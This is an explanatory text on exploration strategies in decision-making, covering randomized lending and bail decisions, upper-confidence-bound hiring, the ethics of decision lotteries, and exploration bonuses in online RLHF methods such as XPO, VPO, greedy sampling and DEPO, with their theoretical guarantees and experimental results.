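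1 / (1 + exp(−score))

An applicant with a score of −1 has a 27% chance of getting a loan, one with −3 has about 5%, and one with −5 has 0.7%. Most of the experimental loans therefore go to people near the cut-off, who are likely to cost the lender least. The lender never randomly refuses an applicant whom the model expects to repay. However, labels from the lowest-scoring applicants will be scarce.

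Kilbertus and colleagues tested such rules on rearrest records from Broward County, Florida. Each rule decided whom to release over 200 rounds and learned only from the people it released. A fixed threshold did slightly better at first, but the randomized rules soon overtook it. After about 100 rounds they were also ahead on total benefit, even counting the benefit lost to exploration. They also released white and non-white defendants at more similar rates. The researchers treated the records as complete, although the records probably had selective labels of their own.

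### Interviewing the most uncertain candidates

A lottery can waste effort on people whose prospects are already clear. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) instead favour applicants about whom the data provide the least information. They studied 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their written applications, so nobody knows whether the company would have hired them after an interview.

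The researchers compared two algorithms that predict the chance of an interview leading to a hire. Both started with records from 2016 and 2017, then kept learning from outcomes up to April 2019. The first simply picked the applicants with the best predictions. The second used an *upper confidence bound* (UCB) and ranked applicants by

predicted chance + 1.96 × uncertainty

The uncertainty is larger for applicants whose features are unusual in the training data. Suppose two applicants both have a predicted chance of 20%, with uncertainties of 2 and 10 percentage points. Their scores are about 24% and 40%, so the second gets the interview. As outcomes for similar people come in, the uncertainty shrinks, and such applicants keep getting interviews only if those outcomes are good.

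| Who selects | Estimated share hired after interview | Black or Hispanic share of those selected |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Ordinary algorithm | 32% | 4.2% |
| UCB algorithm | 27% | 24.3% |

Both algorithms greatly outperformed the recruiters. Because it explored, the UCB algorithm led to about 5 fewer hires per 100 interviews than the ordinary algorithm, and whatever it learned did not make up for this within the 16 months studied. The UCB algorithm had no diversity target, so the increase in Black and Hispanic candidates was a by-product. Versions that did not use race, ethnicity or gender also selected more of these candidates than recruiters did.

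The hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates, because many of the applicants they selected never had an interview. Li and colleagues inferred the missing outcomes by weighting the outcomes of similar applicants who were interviewed. This assumes that recruiters were not acting on unrecorded information, which is plausible here because they never met the applicants and saw little beyond the recorded data. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, which made it possible to test this assumption. Applicants chosen by stricter recruiters did no better in interviews than those chosen by more lenient ones, so the stricter recruiters don't seem to have had useful unrecorded information.

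The study's main weakness is that the algorithm couldn't explore freely. If it selected 50 theatre graduates for interview but recruiters had interviewed only five of them, it could learn only from those five. The results therefore can't show what would happen if it chose people whom recruiters always reject. Hiring decisions also reflect the company's own judgement, so an algorithm that learns from them can copy any bias in the interviews.

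### Is it acceptable to decide by lottery?

Randomly choosing whom to release from jail seems unjust, because two defendants with identical files would be treated differently for reasons unrelated to either of them. If the one who was released then attacks someone, the victim is harmed by a risk the court took to collect information, and to which the victim never agreed. In medicine, withholding a treatment at random could kill a patient whom a doctor had good reason to treat. Kilbertus and colleagues accept that releasing everyone by coin flip would be unethical, and say that criminal justice needs a wider debate about random decisions.

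The main reply is that a fixed rule also harms people, but nobody sees its mistakes. Suppose a court's rule detains 1,000 defendants, 800 of whom would have returned for trial. Releasing 2% of the 1,000 at random would free 20 people, about four of whom would fail to appear. The court would record those four failures but not the 800 unnecessary detentions under the fixed rule, so it could go on making the same mistake with every new group of defendants.

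Many courts already assign cases roughly at random, so some defendants go to jail because they got a strict judge. An official lottery would at least make the role of chance public, and the court could exclude dangerous defendants from it.

This reply justifies some exploration, but not every experiment. It is most convincing when the decision-maker doesn't know which option is better and a mistake would be small and reversible. For a hospital, offering extra tests to a random sample of patients who would normally go untested is much easier to defend than withholding treatment, although an invasive test has its own risks. Lending carries risks for the applicant too, because a default can damage their credit record. If a company has a fixed number of interviews, giving one to a candidate it is unsure about takes it from someone else.

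### Optimism about unfamiliar responses

Chatbot developers face fewer of these objections, since showing an unusual response to a paid judge costs little. But they have trouble deciding which responses to try, because there are an enormous number of possibilities.

*Optimism* means treating each option as if its quality were at the top of its plausible range, as the UCB hiring algorithm does. Suppose the reward for a familiar response lies between 1.9 and 2.1, and the reward for an unfamiliar one lies between 0.5 and 2.5. An optimistic method favours the unfamiliar response. If that response is bad, judges' verdicts will lower the top of its range and the policy will drop it. A pessimistic method would choose the familiar response.

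Calculating such a range for every response would take too much computing with a large language model. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduced a less compute-intensive method, XPO, which adds one term to DPO's training objective. This *exploration bonus* encourages the policy to give less probability to responses drawn from the reference policy, which leaves more for other responses. Xie and colleagues presented XPO as the first practical exploration method for RLHF with a proof that it uses data efficiently.

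### Three results that seem to conflict

Three papers from September and October 2025 reached very different conclusions about optimism. In the first, *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) prove that some optimistic methods can keep collecting uninformative comparisons. Their examples use a single prompt, verdicts that follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and rewards between 0 and a maximum, r_max.

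In one example, the possible responses are A, with a reward of 1, and B and C, each with a reward of 0. A method called VPO draws both responses in each pair from the current policy, and its bonus favours responses that might be much better than those of a fixed comparison policy, which mostly gives A. If the first pair doesn't include A, the data can't rule out that B and C are far better than A. The policy therefore gives B and C almost all the time, and the next pair is very likely to compare them again. The developer keeps learning about B versus C but learns nothing about A.

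This bad start has a probability of at least 16%, and the policy can then remain at least half a point short of the best one for exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds. With a maximum reward of 1 and a KL penalty strength of β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds. The proof requires r_max/β to be at least 3, so it doesn't apply when the penalty is strong.

Drawing one response from the reference policy, which is how Li and Yan interpret XPO, would help in this example but can fail in another. Suppose the reference policy nearly always gives a poor response and rarely gives either of two much better ones. Most comparisons will then be between a good response and the poor one. The good one wins, and the developer doesn't learn which of the two good responses is better. The proven harm is much smaller here, a shortfall of at least 0.01 with a probability of at least 1 in 64.

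Li and Yan propose comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and updating the comparison policy each round. Their upper bound on the total shortfall after T rounds grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), without the exponential factors in earlier guarantees. Those guarantees grow only as √T, however, so the learning Li and Yan guarantee is slower in the long run. The proof covers a single prompt with a limited number of responses, and the simplest form of the result also assumes that the reference policy doesn't strongly favour responses people dislike.

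The second paper, *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025), questions whether the usual bonus is optimistic at all. Under its definition, an optimistic bonus must push harder for responses that earlier policies gave less often. In theoretical work, the bonus usually encourages the reward model to make the highest achievable score, after the KL penalty, as large as possible. Li, Oh and Li prove that training with this bonus leads to the same policies as training without it.

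This happens because adding ten points to the reward model's score for every response to a prompt raises the bonus without changing the predicted verdicts or the policy. But the result depends on the form of the bonus. The version of VPO that Li and Yan analyse subtracts the average score under the comparison policy, so adding ten points to every score leaves the bonus unchanged. Li, Oh and Li also accept that the practical versions of XPO and VPO have been effective, and they show that both fit within their corrected family of bonuses.

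The third result is Wu and colleagues' proof that a developer doesn't need a bonus. Their method, *greedy sampling*, uses the estimated rewards as they are. The proof requires a KL penalty, rewards between 0 and 1, a finite set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, and a second response drawn from the reference policy. A version of the proof works without the Bradley-Terry formula. In simulations with six possible responses and β = 1, greedy sampling did about as well as optimism, though its total shortfall was slightly larger.

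### Why the strength of the penalty matters

These results are easier to reconcile with the earlier limit on how rare the KL penalty lets a response become, because the same reasoning limits how common one can become. For a response a with reward R(a),

π(a) / π_ref(a) = exp(R(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(R/β) over the reference policy's responses. If every reward is between 0 and 1, both exp(R(a)/β) and Z lie between 1 and exp(1/β). The ratio must therefore lie between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β).

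| Penalty strength β | Lowest possible ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 1/22,000 | 22,000 |
| 0.02 | 1/(5 × 10²¹) | 5 × 10²¹ |

With β = 1, the best policy gives no response more than 2.7 times as often as the reference policy does. Any response it gives often is therefore fairly common in the reference policy's samples, so the developer will see it without searching for it. With β = 0.1, the best policy might rely on a response that is up to 22,000 times rarer under the reference policy, and random sampling could easily miss that response.

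The proof for greedy sampling allows for this, because its bound on the shortfall includes the factor exp(1/β). Even with logarithmic growth, thousands of wasted rounds are possible when that factor is 22,000. VPO fails for about half that number of rounds in the first example. Greedy sampling is therefore well supported when the penalty is strong, but better exploration could still help when the penalty is weak, as long as the method also picks useful comparisons.

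Developers often use weak penalties. Li and Yan report that the best penalty values for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, were about 0.01 to 0.02. Its rewards were not limited to the range 0 to 1, so the last row of the table is only a rough guide for InstructGPT.

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the greedy-sampling proof, studies a wider class of penalties and returns to optimism by adding a bonus for uncertain responses. Its method also compares responses from the current and previous policies, and its total shortfall grows logarithmically. Calculating the uncertainty in every round can take a lot of computation, so the paper offers a second method that avoids it.

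### What exploration has added in experiments

Exploration bonuses have produced small gains on ordinary prompts. Li, Oh and Li trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a reward model as the judge. The policy trained with DPO beat the starting model 73.1% of the time, compared with 72.4% for XPO and 74.3% to 75.0% for three versions of their own bonus.

The gains were larger on mathematics problems whose correct answers the model seldom found. The researchers started with about 17,000 problems, removed 5,000 that the model Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts, and trained on the rest. They gave each policy 16 attempts at every problem in three standard tests. On average, the DPO policy solved 57% of problems at least once, compared with 62% to 63% for the policies trained with a bonus.

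In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) base the bonus on past comparisons, much as the hiring algorithm used past interviews. Their method, DEPO, represents each response by 512 numbers derived from a language model's internal activity, and each pair of responses by the difference between their numbers. Pairs unlike earlier ones get a larger bonus. The bonus shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of similar comparisons, so it falls to about a tenth when that number goes from 10 to 1,000.

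They compared DEPO with DPO, XPO and POPO, an earlier method with an exploration bonus. The first two columns show results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after three rounds. The first is AlpacaEval 2, which tests how well a model follows general instructions, and the second uses new prompts similar to those in training. The coding columns show the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved on the first attempt after training with each method.

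| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Win rate, similar prompts | Easy coding | Medium coding | Hard coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.1 | 72.5% | 57.6% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| XPO | 38.2 | 72.9% | 58.4% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| POPO | 40.1 | 73.2% | 58.2% | 15.0% | 9.2% |
| DEPO | 41.6 | 74.1% | 62.5% | 18.8% | 9.7% |

DEPO came first in every column, but some of its leads are too small to be reliable. When the training judge scored responses to AlpacaEval prompts, DEPO had a win rate of 92.8% and POPO had 92.4%. A separate test of DEPO using the same method to choose pairs gave 92.5%, so the lead over POPO could be chance.

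It is also unclear how much the uncertainty bonus contributed. To save time, the practical version of DEPO applies the bonus only to pairs it has already collected, and adds it inside a logistic function. At the default setting, a typical bonus is about 0.02. By the published formula, a bonus of that size changes the exploration term's influence on a response by at most about 2%, although the effect can be larger for very unusual pairs. Still, DEPO's comparisons covered a wider range of responses than those of the other methods.

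The choice of responses to compare also affected the win rate, which was 92.5% when both came from the current policy and 91.7% when one came from the previous policy and the other from the reference policy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the second kind of pair is often too easy to judge, which fits Li and Yan's example of good responses that keep beating a poor one. But the test changed both halves of the pair, so it doesn't isolate the effect of using the reference policy.

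In the coding experiment, DEPO solved about 4 percentage points more of the easy and medium problems than the next best method, but only 0.3 points more of the hard ones. Exploration should help most when good answers are rare, so a larger gain on hard problems would have been more convincing. A model of this size may be unable to write many correct solutions to the hard problems, and the bonus can only reward programs that the model produces.

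Software checked the answers in both the mathematics and coding experiments, so an unusual solution could win its comparison if it worked. Human judges may mark down a good response because it is unfamiliar, and exploration would then add it to the preference data with the wrong label.
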